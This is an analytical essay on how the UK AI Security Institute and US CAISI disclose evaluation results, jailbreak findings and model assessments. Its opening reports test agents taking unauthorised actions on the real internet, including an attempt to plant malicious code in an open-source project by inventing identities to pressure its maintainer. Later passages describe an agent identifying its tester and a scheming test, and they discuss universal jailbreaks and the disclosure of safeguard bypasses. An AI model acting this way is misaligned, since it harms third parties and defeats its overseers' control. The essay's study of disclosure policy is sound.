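In ten of those runs, AI agents took unauthorised action on the live internet that affected real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The institute counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. A human maintainer caught the code and rejected it. The institute found no evidence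 of real-world harm, but acknowledged that the agents had come close to succeeding in several cases.

The behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour. Before publishing anything, UK AISI told GitHub, the site that hosted the project. The two organisations then worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users the agents had contacted. The institute also contacted other affected parties.

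The public learned of the discovery a week later, through an institute blog post that Cyber Daily dates to 4 August. The post does not identify the open-source project or its maintainer. UK AISI wrote that it was continuing to investigate with Anthropic and OpenAI, but did not give the dates when it had told them or ministers.

The people who could limit the damage therefore heard first, as they usually do when security researchers find a flaw in someone else's software. The institute also published a 35-page technical report that, according to the legal news service Out-Law, listed five possible contributing factors, several of them the institute's own doing. In some runs it had misconfigured the prompt, which led the agent to treat the task as solvable only by going beyond the permitted scope. It had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, and it had no system designed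 to monitor the test as it ran. Staff had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models, and the institute conceded that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

This disclosure is good but not conclusive evidence that UK AISI will publish things that embarrass it. GitHub and several strangers already knew something had happened, so keeping quiet would have been a big risk. OpenAI and Anthropic had also just disclosed similar incidents, which made it easier to admit to one. But the institute could have put out a short, vague statement, and it gained nothing obvious from publicising the faulty prompts. It also acknowledged what it didn't know. The technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, describes it as "uncertain" how far the model understood that it was acting against real people.

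The independent checks on this account are weaker. UK AISI said it intended to have METR review the incident but had not yet settled the scope, and the institute is one of METR's funders. Anthropic planned its own assessment of the transcripts, which is useful, but Anthropic's model caused most of the trouble. The institute published follow-ups on its security changes on 1 October and on why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack on 23 October.

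### Open code and secret questions

UK AISI has been much more willing to publish its software than its test questions. In April 2024 it released Inspect, the toolkit its staff use to write and run tests. Inspect handles prompts, long conversations, the tools an agent uses, and grading by another model. That November the institute released dozens of ready-made evaluations as Inspect Evals. In June 2026 it added an engineering playbook, which AISI says includes parts of the software behind its own evaluations. It has since released smaller tools for reading transcripts of long tests and for deciding when a test has run long enough.

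The February 2024 rule about confidential methods has been narrower in practice than it sounded. The institute freely publishes its general methods, including its statistics and its advice on getting the best performance out of a model, and mainly keeps specific tasks and their answers confidential.

A university or another government can use the open code to run tests in the same way and find bugs in the software, but it can't check a particular score. For example, when the UK AI Security Institute compared open-weight models with closed ones, it reported average success on 70 of its own hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Anyone with enough money could copy those settings, but they couldn't reproduce the result without the same 70 tasks.

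This problem has probably grown. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how the institute moved from adapting public hacking challenges to building its own, because the public ones were too simple and unrealistic. The new tests are better, but outsiders have less to check them against.

There are still strong reasons to keep the questions secret. Questions on the open web can end up in training data, and a model that has seen the answers may score well without having the skill. In biology and chemistry, a good answer key could itself be dangerous. AISI has also said that detailed work on how an attack might happen often requires highly sensitive information about potential attackers.

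It is less certain how well the secrecy works. A developer usually runs its model on its own computers, so a tester's questions pass through the company's systems, and the tester relies on the company not to keep or study them. The model being tested can also learn about the tester. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its sealed test environments identified the institute by name, despite countermeasures, and pieced together a timeline of some of its research.

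Withholding the code for a published method may also give less protection than it used to. In October 2026 the institute published a test of whether AI coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from limited published information. If they can, restricting access to a risky tool does little good once its developer has described it in a paper.

### How the selection could mislead

The biggest problem for readers is probably that they can't tell why UK AISI has published nothing about a model. The institute may not have tested it, may have found nothing interesting, or may have found something it won't publish. In 2024 it had too few staff to test every released model, and it chose which to test partly by how much computing power had been used to train them. What it publishes therefore depends on both which models it tests and which results it chooses to release.

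AISI says its researchers share negative as well as positive results with one another, partly to avoid repeating work. It has made no equivalent promise to the public, but it does not appear to publish only alarming results. In 2026 it reported, jointly with CAISI, that the Kimi K3 model trailed the leading American closed models at hacking, and that filtering the training data of some biological models was an effective safeguard, though not necessarily a lasting one.

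The results the institute publishes can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is. The institute expects many of its scores to be too low. It described the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", and wrote that the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The second remark most naturally means that the tests hadn't found the models' limits, rather than that the institute was holding results back, since it based the remark on the new behaviour it had seen.

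Other features of the same test made the models look stronger. Their safeguards were off, and nobody was defending the network. A mistake in the setup let the models start further inside the network than staff intended, although they still had no login details. UK AISI disclosed all of this. Peter Haigh of the NCSC added that the results didn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

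News reports don't always include these caveats. *The Jakarta Post* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, and Engadget put that figure in its headline, "OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours". That was the fastest run. The median run took about three times as long, which Engadget mentioned only further down. UK AISI can't control headlines, but it could lead with the median and leave the fastest time for the technical report.

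Trend figures also go out of date quickly. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and the Trends Report repeated that figure in December. By February the institute had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, and new models then beat that trend too. Anyone planning around the Trends Report was therefore using an estimate that lasted about two months. The institute published the revision, and there was little more it could do.

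Findings about bad behaviour need the most care. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the Oxford researcher Harry Mayne argued that a model is only scheming if it acts of its own volition, and another researcher complained about papers that try a single prompt and announce a discovery. UK AISI's Astra test was more thorough, because it compared three models and was repeated with stricter instructions. But the 29.2% rate comes from one simulated scenario and doesn't show how often Astra would do the same in ordinary use. UK AISI acknowledged the main weakness, that a model may behave differently once it notices signs of a simulation, and claimed only that Astra could "possibly" attempt the same thing outside one.

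The institute generally responds to worries about selective publication by saying that its tests aren't comprehensive and that it doesn't call any system safe. That is honest, but it doesn't help readers work out what it means when the institute publishes nothing. Medicine has a partial remedy for a similar problem. Many journals refuse to publish a clinical trial unless the researchers registered it before they began, so that trials with unwelcome results can't disappear unnoticed.

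UK AISI could publish a register too, perhaps six months after each model's release, listing the models it tested, the subjects it covered and the results it was withholding, with a broad reason for each. This might reveal which companies had refused to take part, and ministers would probably object. But it wouldn't give away any test questions, and the commercial case for hiding that a test took place is weak once the model is on sale.

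## Reporting weak safeguards to developers before the public

When UK AISI's test agents reached the real internet in July 2026, the institute told GitHub before it told the public. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a weakness first tells whoever can fix it and publishes later on an agreed timetable. Both institutes follow a similar practice, borrowed from software security, when they find a way past an AI model's safeguards. Some of the conditions that make it work for software don't hold for AI.

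### How it works for software

After a long dispute, researchers and software vendors settled on a compromise for disclosing flaws in widely used programs. The finder reports the flaw privately, the vendor gets a limited time to fix it, and then the finder publishes. If the finder published at once, attackers would learn about the flaw before anyone could fix it. If the finder told only the vendor, the vendor might ignore the report for years.

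The best-known go-between is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has done this work since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, describe how it takes in reports, works out fixes with every affected vendor, and publishes an advisory once the fixes are out. The wait before publication usually lasts a few months. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, made 90 days the most familiar limit, though CERT/CC's default is 45 days.

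The deadline gives the vendor a reason to fix the flaw quickly, because the vendor can't block publication. Publication also helps the product's users, who can install the fix or, if there isn't one, stop using the product.

### What is public about the government version

Most of what outsiders know about the institutes' practice comes from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both posted on 12 September 2025. Coordinated disclosure has six steps when applied to a government test, and some are much better documented than others.

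| Step | What is public |
|---|---|
| Find the weakness | The companies described the access they gave and, in broad terms, what testers found |
| Judge how serious it is | OpenAI triaged UK AISI's reports; neither institute appears to have published a scale of its own |
| Tell the developer | Well documented: OpenAI and UK AISI met about once a week, and Anthropic kept daily contact at critical times |
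| Retest the fix | Documented for several cases, usually without figures |
| Agree the wording | Undocumented |
| Publish | In 2025 the companies published the details and the institutes linked to them |

UK AISI and the two companies probably reached some agreement on wording. The institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* came out on the same day as the two company posts and referred readers to them for the findings, which would be hard to arrange without sharing drafts. In it, the institute said its safeguard work was meant to help governments understand AI's risks and to help developers make their systems more secure. Informing the public wasn't a stated purpose, which may be why the institute was content to let the companies publish the findings.

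### The findings of 2025

ChatGPT Agent is an OpenAI product that browses the web and uses other software for a user. CAISI had early access to it, and in July 2025 CAISI staff attacked the released version. They found two new security flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where they were logged in.

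CAISI's testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, then built an attack that worked about half the time. (CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributed the early misjudgement to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI's post attributes it to CAISI.) The testers reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The public learned of the attack about two months later. OpenAI did not report whether anyone else had used the flaws in the meantime.

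The software industry's disclosure model suited this case because OpenAI runs the product on its own systems, so one fix protected everyone at once, and the people at risk were its own customers.

From May 2025, UK AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Each time the testers found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the testers tried again. This continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

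UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by fixing how it enforced its policies, and to others by retraining the filters. It did not publish how serious each weakness was, how long each took to fix, or how many it had fixed before the models came out.

OpenAI reported UK AISI's verdict that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end of testing, developing a general method of getting past them took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably ban an attacker before they finished. This is encouraging but partly a prediction, because the testers worked with the banning system off.

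Anthropic gave both institutes access to several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations for attempts at misuse. The institutes tested the classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release, and Anthropic described five groups of findings. It patched one group of weaknesses, but it redesigned the safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak because a patch would have left similar techniques working.

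Anthropic wrote in its post that the testers had recently produced another universal jailbreak, which the company was using to improve its safeguards. Under a strict reading of coordinated disclosure, Anthropic would have waited for the fix before publishing. But the post gave attackers little they could use, and readers learned that the defences still had a weakness. More developers could disclose unfixed weaknesses in this way.

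### The findings of 2026

UK AISI was more forthcoming about GPT-5.5. Its testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the testers were expert red-teamers, so an ordinary criminal might need much longer. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the deployed version stopped the institute from checking the final result. The public therefore learned that a serious weakness had existed and that the institute hadn't confirmed the repair, which is more useful than most of the other published findings.

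UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, some within hours, according to the security firm Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks the institute had reported, then launched the model, although UK AISI expected more testing to turn up similar attacks.

OpenAI explained in the card that it worries less about a jailbreak that works on a single task, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of steps and an attacker would need a new trick for each one. But UK AISI had found a jailbreak that kept working through long tasks, so OpenAI was relying on its remaining safeguards, such as monitoring and account enforcement, to catch any misuse that followed. That may have been reasonable, but outsiders can't easily judge, because the card's safeguards chapter is a public summary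 of an internal report and leaves out details that might help attackers.

Disclosure went worst with Anthropic's Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026 alongside Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards offered to a small group of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable's safeguards, and their report came to the US government's attention. On 12 June the government responded with export controls on foreign users. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The controls lasted until 30 June.

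During those weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but refused harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI doesn't appear to have published its own report on these tests, perhaps because of the June halt on its assessments that Transformer reported.

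Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the government had overreacted, but it reasonably complained that industry and government had no agreed way to rate how bad a jailbreak was. Without one, officials had to choose between ignoring the report and blocking the model.

### Weaknesses with no complete fix

A software flaw is usually a mistake in particular lines of code that a programmer can correct. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University policy centre, explained that a model's weaknesses are harder to pin down because its behaviour comes from its training data, though they can still be easy to exploit. Developers therefore tend to train a filter to recognise an attack's technique, and the filter catches most attempts. Anthropic thinks making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

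How much a developer can do quickly is disputed. Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks, because fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that defenders can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Cases from 2026 support both views. Anthropic needed less than three weeks to block the technique Amazon had reported, but UK AISI found new techniques in every round of testing on GPT-5.6.

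"Publish once there's a fix" is not a clear rule when the fix stops only some attempts. Suppose that a filter stops 99 attempts in 100, and that an attacker can keep trying with the same chance each time. The attacker has about a 10% chance of getting through within 10 attempts and about a 63% chance within 100. Whether the filter is a good fix can therefore depend on whether the developer bans people after a few failures. A report that gives only the 99% figure leaves out how many attempts an attacker gets, which matters as much.

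### Weaknesses that several models share

Many AI models have similar designs and training, so a technique that defeats one may defeat others. Research by either Barton-Cooper or Gleave (they don't specify which) found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) concluded that findings like UK AISI's on GPT-5.5 are problems of coordination between companies rather than one vendor's bugs.

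CERT/CC deals with a shared software flaw by telling every affected vendor at once. AI developers have made it harder for outside researchers to do the same. OpenAI and Anthropic pay people to find biological and chemical jailbreaks, but only under non-disclosure agreements, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave found it unclear whether someone who signs one may tell a second company about the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme for jailbreaks that enable hacking in Fable 5 is better, because it requires no such agreement and lets people warn other developers. Whether a government institute may warn other developers depends on its confidentiality terms, which aren't public.

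Shared weaknesses also complicate the question of severity. Anthropic has published a draft scale for hacking jailbreaks, running from 0 to 4, with each level several times worse than the one below. It combines four judgements:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to use;
- how easily an attacker could learn of it.

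The first of these depends on what other tools are available. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find it that December would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Anthropic applied similar logic to Fable 5. Its staff found that several weaker models could identify the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report, and that every model they tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could produce the one working demonstration of an attack.

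That was a fair point about Fable 5, but the argument could fail in other cases. If three models share a weakness, each developer could point to the other two and claim that its own model adds nothing. The draft is unclear on whether a rival model that needs the same jailbreak counts as an available tool. It shouldn't, or the most widespread weaknesses would get the lowest scores.

### Released weights and the people at risk

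A developer that has published a model's weights can't recall them. It can strengthen the next version, but existing copies keep the weakness. The copies don't include the filters that ran on the developer's servers, and anyone can retrain a copy to refuse less. *Policy Pulse* warned that reporting programmes now have to account for these altered versions, which nobody controls. Companies that host the model for customers can add their own filters, so a tester should probably warn the large hosts as well as the developer. But there is little point in delaying publication for a fix that will never reach most copies.

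Jailbreaks also often put different people at risk than software flaws do. The victims of a software flaw are usually the program's users, who can protect themselves once they know about it. If a chatbot helps someone attack a hospital's network, the hospital may never have used the chatbot, in which case it can't protect itself by installing an update or canceling a subscription. One of the best arguments for publishing software flaws is that users need to know about them, and this argument is much weaker for most jailbreaks. It did apply to the ChatGPT Agent flaws because that attack targeted the product's own users.

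### The British attempt to adapt the practice

The NCSC and UK AISI discussed these problems in a joint blog post, *From bugs to bypasses*, in September 2025. Robert Kirk of UK AISI wrote it with an NCSC technical director identified only as Kate S. They started from the NCSC's existing guidance for software, according to the trade magazine Professional Security, and drew on UK AISI's experience of testing safeguards and helping to judge a public contest in attacking AI agents. They called a way past a model's protections a "safeguard bypass" and considered programmes that invite outsiders to report bypasses, with or without a reward.

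The two agencies broadly welcomed such programmes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They advised developers to define clearly what counts as a success, to look for weaknesses themselves and deal with those first, and to make reports easy to track and reproduce. They also warned that sorting the reports could take a lot of work, and that a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer.

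This advice is sensible, but it mostly covers the easier part of the problem. Kirk and his co-author left the harder questions for research: how to judge severity when nobody knows how people will use the model, how to mitigate a weakness, how companies might cooperate on attacks that work on several models, and how open the programmes should be. Their advice was for developers who receive reports, and it did not commit UK AISI to any timetable for publishing its own findings.

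The NCSC's *Vulnerability disclosure Toolkit v2* recommends a dedicated email address or web form for vulnerability reports, so that they reach someone who can act on them. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 AI companies and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks.

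A reporting channel doesn't guarantee an answer. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to xAI's address for safety reports, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step help with a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. An institute with an access agreement presumably has named contacts and would be more likely to get an answer, but its findings may also affect companies it has no agreement with.

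### An invented case: three developers, two replies

Suppose that UK AISI finds a technique that makes models from three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, help plan attacks on business networks. It tells all three on 1 March. Alder updates its filters within ten days, and a retest shows that they stop 99% of attempts. Birch reaches 80% by May and explains that going further would block too much ordinary programming. Cedar sends only an automated reply. On 30 May, 90 days after the report, Cedar's model is still as vulnerable as before.

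The institute could publish everything on day 90, as a software researcher might. Cedar would have a strong reason to act, and other researchers could check the finding. But criminals could use the method on Cedar's model the same day. They could use it on Birch's too, since a technique that works one time in five will probably work within a few tries unless Birch bans them first. The businesses at risk could do very little with the information.

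The institute could instead publish a notice that names the three companies and describes how serious the weakness was and how far each had fixed it, but leaves out the method. Cedar's customers and its government could then press Cedar to respond. Criminals would learn from the notice that Cedar's model was worth attacking, though many would find that out by trying. Project Zero has done something similar for software since July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a new finding to the vendor, it announces the vendor, the product and the deadline but no technical details. However, outsiders would have to trust the institute, and Cedar could deny the finding. Having a second institute reproduce it first would help.

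The institute could also say nothing, which would give attackers no help and avoid a dispute with Cedar. This works only while nobody else finds the technique, and a team that can find it in a few hours should assume that others can find it eventually. Silence also gives Cedar an unfair advantage over Alder and Birch, which have annoyed some of their users with extra refusals while Cedar has kept its model as permissive as before without penalty.

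I would not want the method published in this case, and the severity notice seems clearly better than silence. But if the technique helped with pathogens, far fewer criminals would stumble on it and the harm could be much greater, so the institute would have a better case for going to Cedar's government first and naming nobody for a while. If Cedar had released its weights, there would be no fix to wait for, so the institute could publish the notice as soon as the main hosting companies had added filters.

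### What no public policy settles

Neither institute appears to have published any deadline. For an unreleased model, the launch date is a kind of deadline, but the developer sets it and decides whether to launch with a known weakness. A proper policy would have to specify when the period starts, such as the day of the report or the day of release, and what happens if the developer has only a partial fix when the period ends.

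It is also unclear who decides when a tester and a developer disagree about severity. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers before release. In his experience, companies listen but dispute how serious a finding is and set their own timetables for responding. He and Barton-Cooper want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, notify every affected company and publish statistics. FAR.AI would be an obvious candidate to work with such a body, but the idea is sound on its merits. FLARE-AI, a free tool that university researchers released in July 2026, is a first step. It sends reports about AI into CERT/CC's process, but it still depends on companies choosing to take part.

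Companies have been quicker than the institutes to write down some rules. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out principles for handling flaws that the company's models find in other people's software. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic also promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks. An institute could publish equivalent rules without revealing anything about a particular model.

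Neither government has published a rule for reporting weak safeguards to developers in rival countries. Both institutes test Chinese models such as Kimi K3. If they found a serious weakness in such a model's safeguards, they would tell the Chinese company first under ordinary coordinated disclosure. That would be the safest course for everyone the model might be used against, but an American official could have trouble explaining it to the White House.

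## The ordinary route to publication at NIST and CAISI

CAISI hasn't published a timetable for disclosing the weaknesses it finds, but its parent agency, NIST, has long-standing rules for publishing other work. CAISI produces three kinds of work: guidance on how to test AI, assessments of named models, and joint work that an outside partner publishes. The guidance shows most clearly how NIST applies its rules.

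### Who approves a NIST paper

According to NIST, every technical manuscript with a NIST author must pass an internal review and then get approval from an editorial review board. Colleagues who know the subject normally do the internal review and look for technical errors. A paper can't leave the agency, including for submission to a journal, until the board approves it.

Some of these details have probably changed. NIST no longer updates its web page on the board, and *Evaluating the Impact of Changes to the Internal Publication Review Policy* (Fung, Hall and colleagues) describes a survey about later changes to the rules. NIST now runs the review through an electronic publications system, but its public pages don't make clear who signs at each step.

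NIST also requires authors to state the uncertainty of any measurement, discourages them from using trade names, and does not evaluate commercial products without a formal agreement. These rules suit an agency that calibrates instruments, but they fit CAISI badly because part of its job is to compare commercial products by name.

*Public Communications* (2008), a Department of Commerce order, sets rules for employees' publications, speeches and dealings with the press. Under the order, an agency can let immediate supervisors approve routine communications. The department's press office, Public Affairs, approves every official news release. In published answers to staff questions, the department said that this approval covers "presentation, style and logistics" and that the office won't change the substance of the science. The order makes an exception for "fundamental research communications",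 which NIST reviews under its own order.

Formally, non-scientists can intervene mainly through the news release. The press office can't change a score, but it can influence the headline, which findings to lead with, and probably the release date, since timing is a matter of logistics.

CAISI's assessments have features of both news and research. NIST posts them on its website much like news items, and the first one came with a statement from the commerce secretary. The press office must approve them if NIST treats them as news releases, but the decision whether to publish should stay with NIST if it treats them as research.

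Federal scientific-integrity policies are meant to stop officials from distorting or suppressing research. The Department of Commerce's definition of scientific information covers data and analyses in any medium, so it includes CAISI test scores. But NIST lists a January 2021 memorandum from President Biden as one of the authorities for its own integrity order. In May 2025 President Trump told agencies to undo changes they had made under that memorandum, so it's uncertain how much of the order still protects CAISI's staff.

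### Guidance: drafts, comments and a change of vocabulary

NIST issues its guidance in numbered series and often publishes a draft before the final version. A suffix on the document number marks the stage, such as "ipd" for initial public draft or "2pd" for second public draft. A document may also go through a final public draft, as NIST's security requirements for controlled unclassified information did. Anyone can comment at each stage, and NIST then revises the text.

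NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced one such draft from CAISI, NIST SP 2400-801, on 24 November 2026. Uplift is how much an AI system adds to what its user could already do, for example in making a chemical weapon. The comment period for this initial public draft lasts 90 days, until 22 February 2027.

"SI" stands for super intelligence. Trump's renaming order covers official documents that aren't statutes, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. So the White House has already changed the wording of a technical document published by the ordinary route. The change probably does little harm to the science, although a reader could easily assume that the guidance is about future systems far beyond today's models.

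CAISI has also published guidance on how to run and report tests. In January 2026 it released an initial draft on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and took comments until 31 March. The draft advises evaluators to begin by documenting what they want to measure and how they will use the results, according to Smith (2026) in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. A statistical guide followed in February. Jamison (2026), in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, explains that the guide distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its likely accuracy on all questions of that kind. A model that solves 27 of 30 maths problems scores 90% on that set, but its success rate on similar problems could be a good deal lower or higher.

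Guidance is probably the easiest thing for CAISI to publish. A document on how to measure uplift doesn't have to reveal how much uplift any model gives, so no developer needs to consent and there may be nothing to classify. The drawback is delay, because several important models can come out during a 90-day comment period.

### The published assessments

CAISI can publish an assessment of a model much faster. Since it took its present form in June 2025, it has published at least six assessments of named models. All six are of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) and Z.ai (which makes GLM). NIST's list of CAISI's output omits only the assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking. The table covers all but the assessment of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026.

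| Published | Model | Design | A main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 19 benchmarks, with four American models for comparison | With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests; the American models answered 8% |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Eight benchmarks and a censorship test in four languages | The most capable Chinese model yet, but behind leading American ones |
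| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five subjects | About eight months behind the American frontier |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Nine benchmarks, plus tests of safeguards and agent security | About as capable as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025 |
| 23 July 2026, with UK AISI | Kimi K3 | 41 exploit-writing tasks and a simulated company network | Reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average; the best American models reached 28.5 |

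The first assessment shows how a news release can frame a finding. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quoted Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as concluding that "American AI dominates". It also reported that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones, because one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model at a similar level of performance. The result is real, but it depends heavily on which American model CAISI chose.

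CAISI's later assessments read more like science. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, a result that does not support the case for American dominance. It also explained how it calculated the eight-month figure.

The method, item response theory, comes from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. Staff find the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescale the abilities so that a 400-point gap means ten times the odds of success.

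GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on this scale and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high, so it would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek solved half the time. CAISI then compared DeepSeek's score with the trend for leading American models to estimate how far it lagged behind them.

A single score doesn't show how much the gap between the models varied by subject. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 97% on one set of competition maths problems, where GPT-5.5 got 100%. On hacking challenges, CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 71% and estimated DeepSeek's score at 32% from a subset of the tasks.

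The estimated lag also depends on the choice of benchmarks. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, its model looked only about two months behind. CAISI wrote that it had committed to its own set of nine tests before seeing the results, and two of them used tasks that weren't public. Committing in advance is good practice, but CAISI doesn't appear to have published the list beforehand, so outsiders have to trust that it did so. UK AISI separately estimated a lag of four to seven months at hacking, which offers some reassurance because CAISI's own figure for GLM-5.2 at hacking was about four months.

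CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most detailed of the 2026 assessments, at 21 pages. It uses a clever method for publishing on dangerous biology. CAISI asked each model sensitive questions and scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answer was right. CAISI could therefore report, without confirming any dangerous fact, that GLM-5.2 answered more of these questions than American models did. The weakness is that a model could look dangerous by giving long, confident and useless answers.

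These model assessments don't seem to go through the drafts and public comments that NIST uses for its numbered series. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, the day NIST released the report, so someone was still editing it after 8 July. The release also came after the June halt on assessments that Transformer reported. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared a week after the model did.

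Publishing quickly has drawbacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, the exploit-writing test, in CAISI's own report. Six days later it scored 24% in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two teams may have used different settings, but readers get no explanation. CAISI published its table of scores for Kimi K2 Thinking without margins of error, despite NIST's rule on uncertainty. NIST has also updated several of these pages after release without listing what changed. A slower review might have caught some of this, but a late assessment of Kimi K3 would have been less useful to anyone deciding whether to use the model.

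### DualChem: a finding under a partner's name

In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI, released a chemistry benchmark called DualChem. It was the first benchmark from Scale's research agreement with CAISI, which they announced in February 2025. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry as the subject.

The benchmark has 600 "dual-use" questions on topics such as designing molecules and making chemicals, where the same knowledge could help a legitimate chemist or a poisoner. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that Scale tested about 30 leading models. They were generally right about half the time, and the best reached about 67%. Models often recognised a question as dual-use and answered it anyway. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the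 benefit low, but they found no such pattern.

Madhu Sehwag, who led the research, said her team wanted to know how much a novice could gain from a chatbot. DualChem can measure that only in part, because it tests the model and not the novice. A direct test would compare people using the chatbot with people using only ordinary tools.

NIST doesn't review papers whose authors all work elsewhere, at least when it has funded the research. If the same rule applies to research agreements, NIST's reviewers see a partner's paper only if a NIST employee is among the authors. A partner could then publish something that CAISI would struggle to clear, or leave out something that CAISI's scientists would have kept in. Scale also has a commercial interest in the relationship. Fenkell said the company could easily build similar tests in any area the government cares about, so it has little reason to publish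 results that would annoy its partner.

Scale keeps the questions where models can't access them, for the same reason UK AISI does. FedScoop reports overall figures without naming any model, so its readers can't tell which chatbot to worry about.

### More than 40 evaluations, five published

In May 2026 NIST announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. By then the center had published three assessments, and its predecessor had published two with UK AISI in late 2024, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. If NIST counts each of these assessments as one evaluation, the public had seen fewer than one in eight.

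It is unclear, however, what NIST counted as an evaluation. It gave the total right after describing tests done under agreements with developers, and referred to "more than 40 such evaluations". If it meant only those tests, the total excludes the DeepSeek and Kimi assessments, and the published share falls to two in more than 40. NIST might also have counted each version of a model separately. The first DeepSeek assessment covered seven models, including the American ones used for comparison, and the DeepSeek V4 Pro assessment drew on results for 35. If NIST counted this way, most of the total may have contributed to something CAISI published.

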